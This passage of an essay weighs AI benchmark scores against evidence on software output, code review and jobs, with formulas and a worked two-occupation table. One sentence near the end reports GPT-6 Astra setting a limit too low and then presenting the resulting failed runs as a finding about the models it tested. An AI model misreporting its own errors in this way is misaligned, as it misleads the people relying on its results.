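Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that people often write tests to confirm one particular fix, so the tests can reject a different solution that works equally well. METR checked a small sample for this problem and found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of 27 problems. In METR's data, the automatic score was mainly too high.

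### More code and somewhat more software

Studies of working programmers avoid some of these problems because they measure what people produce with AI on their own projects. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier.

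Developers who used every generation of AI tool recorded 180% more commits (saved batches of changes). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases (versions that users can install). Comparing the 180% with the 30% is slightly unfair, because the 180% includes agents that work on their own and cannot publish releases directly. Eastwood's MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that the researchers did not estimate those agents' effect on releases. Without the agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases did.

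Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the work that people still do after the code exists, such as reviewing it and preparing a release. They estimate that AI output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In the standard formula for combining two inputs, that value gives:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Both inputs start at 1, and the equal weights are only an example. If AI doubles the amount of code and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. If AI supplies unlimited code, output rises by only 26%, because people cannot review and release it any faster. Courts had a similar limit when a person had to certify every transcript.

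The study also covers four large app stores, where the number of new apps has risen since 2025 but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study leaves out software that companies build for their own use, where extra code may be more valuable.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses internal records from a company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output with AI within a year. The study tracked 802 developers and counted their pull requests (proposed code changes). The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI's share of that increase is uncertain. Comparing each developer's output before and after adopting AI gives a cautious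 estimate of a 1.46-fold increase, and the full 2.09-fold increase is the upper limit.

The changes also got larger, so developers had not simply split the same work into smaller pieces. The share that the company later reversed did not rise, which is encouraging evidence about quality, although that share includes only mistakes that someone noticed and chose to undo. The company was an unusually favourable place to use AI, with no limits on spending.

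Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that software reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The company could make these changes on its own, whereas California's courts needed a ruling before they could record most hearings without a reporter. If an unreviewed change causes a failure, the company still has to answer to its customers.

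The study does not measure jobs, but its figures show no drop in the number of people writing code. Total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number per developer grew by a factor of 2.09, so about 1.5 times as many people must have been submitting them. Some of the additional people were managers who had returned to coding, and the company may have hired others. The company used the extra productivity to produce more, like a hospital that orders more reports when transcription gets faster.

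### Where the comparison with transcription breaks down

Microsoft's 2016 system could only turn speech into text, so people still had to do the rest of a transcription job. Current AI systems can attempt many of those other tasks too. Mazeika and colleagues make a broader version of this argument. Electronic calculators replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, but those people could learn work that calculators could not do. An AI system with general abilities might be able to learn that work too.

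Transcription offers some support for this view, since ambient scribes both transcribe a visit and draft the note. At the company in He and colleagues' study, AI took over much of the review as well as the coding. A bottleneck that needs human work protects jobs only as long as AI cannot do that work.

Current systems also improve much faster than speech recognition did. The error rate on Switchboard calls took 21 years to fall from 43% to 5.8%, while the best score in the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in nine months. Costs are falling too. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra, then about two months old, at about 15% of the cost per task. Employers may therefore have much less time to adjust than hospitals had, and a study can be out of date by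 the time it is published.

The comparison is weakest where a machine can check the finished work, as it can with a formal proof in mathematics. AI systems can now write such proofs, and OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra with helping to solve open problems in the subject. A program verifies that every step of a formal proof follows from earlier steps and the basic rules of mathematics. A person needs to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem, but nobody has to read the rest to know that the proof is correct. Confirming the statement takes little time for Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2.

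A formal proof that passes its check is the finished product, which isn't true of the other kinds of work. The tests in SWE-bench Verified cover only some of what a maintainer wants, and no program can compare a transcript with what a witness said, because it has only the recording. Reviewing a formal proof takes almost no effort, so AI can make thousands of failed attempts without wasting a professional's time.

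Most paid work is easier for a machine to check than a legal memo but harder than a formal proof. Software can verify that a bookkeeper's totals add up, but someone still has to judge whether an expense belongs in the accounts. The more of a job's output a machine can check, the less the history of transcription applies to it.

### From a score to a number of jobs

Suppose a company reports that its AI matches experts on 70% of tasks. If the test resembles GDPval, this means graders rated the AI's work as good as or better than an expert's in 70% of comparisons on the chosen tasks. It does not mean AI can do 70% of anyone's job or that 70% of the workers are unnecessary.

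The effect on employment depends on how much of the job resembles the test and how long the AI's work takes to check. For a fixed amount of output:

labour needed = (1 − s) + s × (r + 1 − w)

Here s is the share of working hours spent on tasks like those in the test, r is the time it takes to review the AI's work divided by the time it takes to do the task, and w is the share of results good enough to use. The formula assumes that a person redoes the unusable results from scratch.

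Two hypothetical occupations each have 100 workers and the same score of 70%. In the first, r, the time to check the AI's work as a share of the time to do the task, is 27%, as in GDPval (109 minutes out of 404). In the second, software does most of the checking.

| | Occupation A | Occupation B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the test | 70% | 70% |
| Hours spent on tasks like the test | 30% | 90% |
| Review time | 27% | 5% |
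| Workers needed for the same output | 87 | 42 |
| Workers needed if customers order 20% more | 105 | 50 |

With a modest rise in demand, occupation A grows while occupation B loses half its jobs, even though the AI is equally good at both. Rules about responsibility also affect employment. If a new law required a professional to check every result in occupation B as thoroughly as in occupation A, occupation B would need 61 workers instead of 42 for the same output.

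Supporting a claim about jobs would require measurements that the published scores do not include. Researchers would have to record how workers spend their hours, time them reviewing AI output in normal working conditions, count the serious mistakes they miss, and estimate how much more customers buy when the price falls. Even then, only employment figures can confirm a prediction, and they arrive late. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers the newest models close to expert level at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but notes that computer work is only one part of most jobs.

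Epoch AI came closer to testing whole jobs by giving six AI models 11 tasks from its own employees' work, such as designing a graphic and drafting a short research article (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Reviewers applied the same standards as they would to a colleague. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Every result would have needed correction or been unusable. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, which left 22% of the runs without an answer, and then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the newer models met the standard for employees when Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November.

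The 65% probably understates what AI can already do at Epoch. Hong and colleagues removed one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch has now partly automated that step. If researchers drop each task once AI can do it, the average score may stay well below 100% while employees hand over more of their work to AI.
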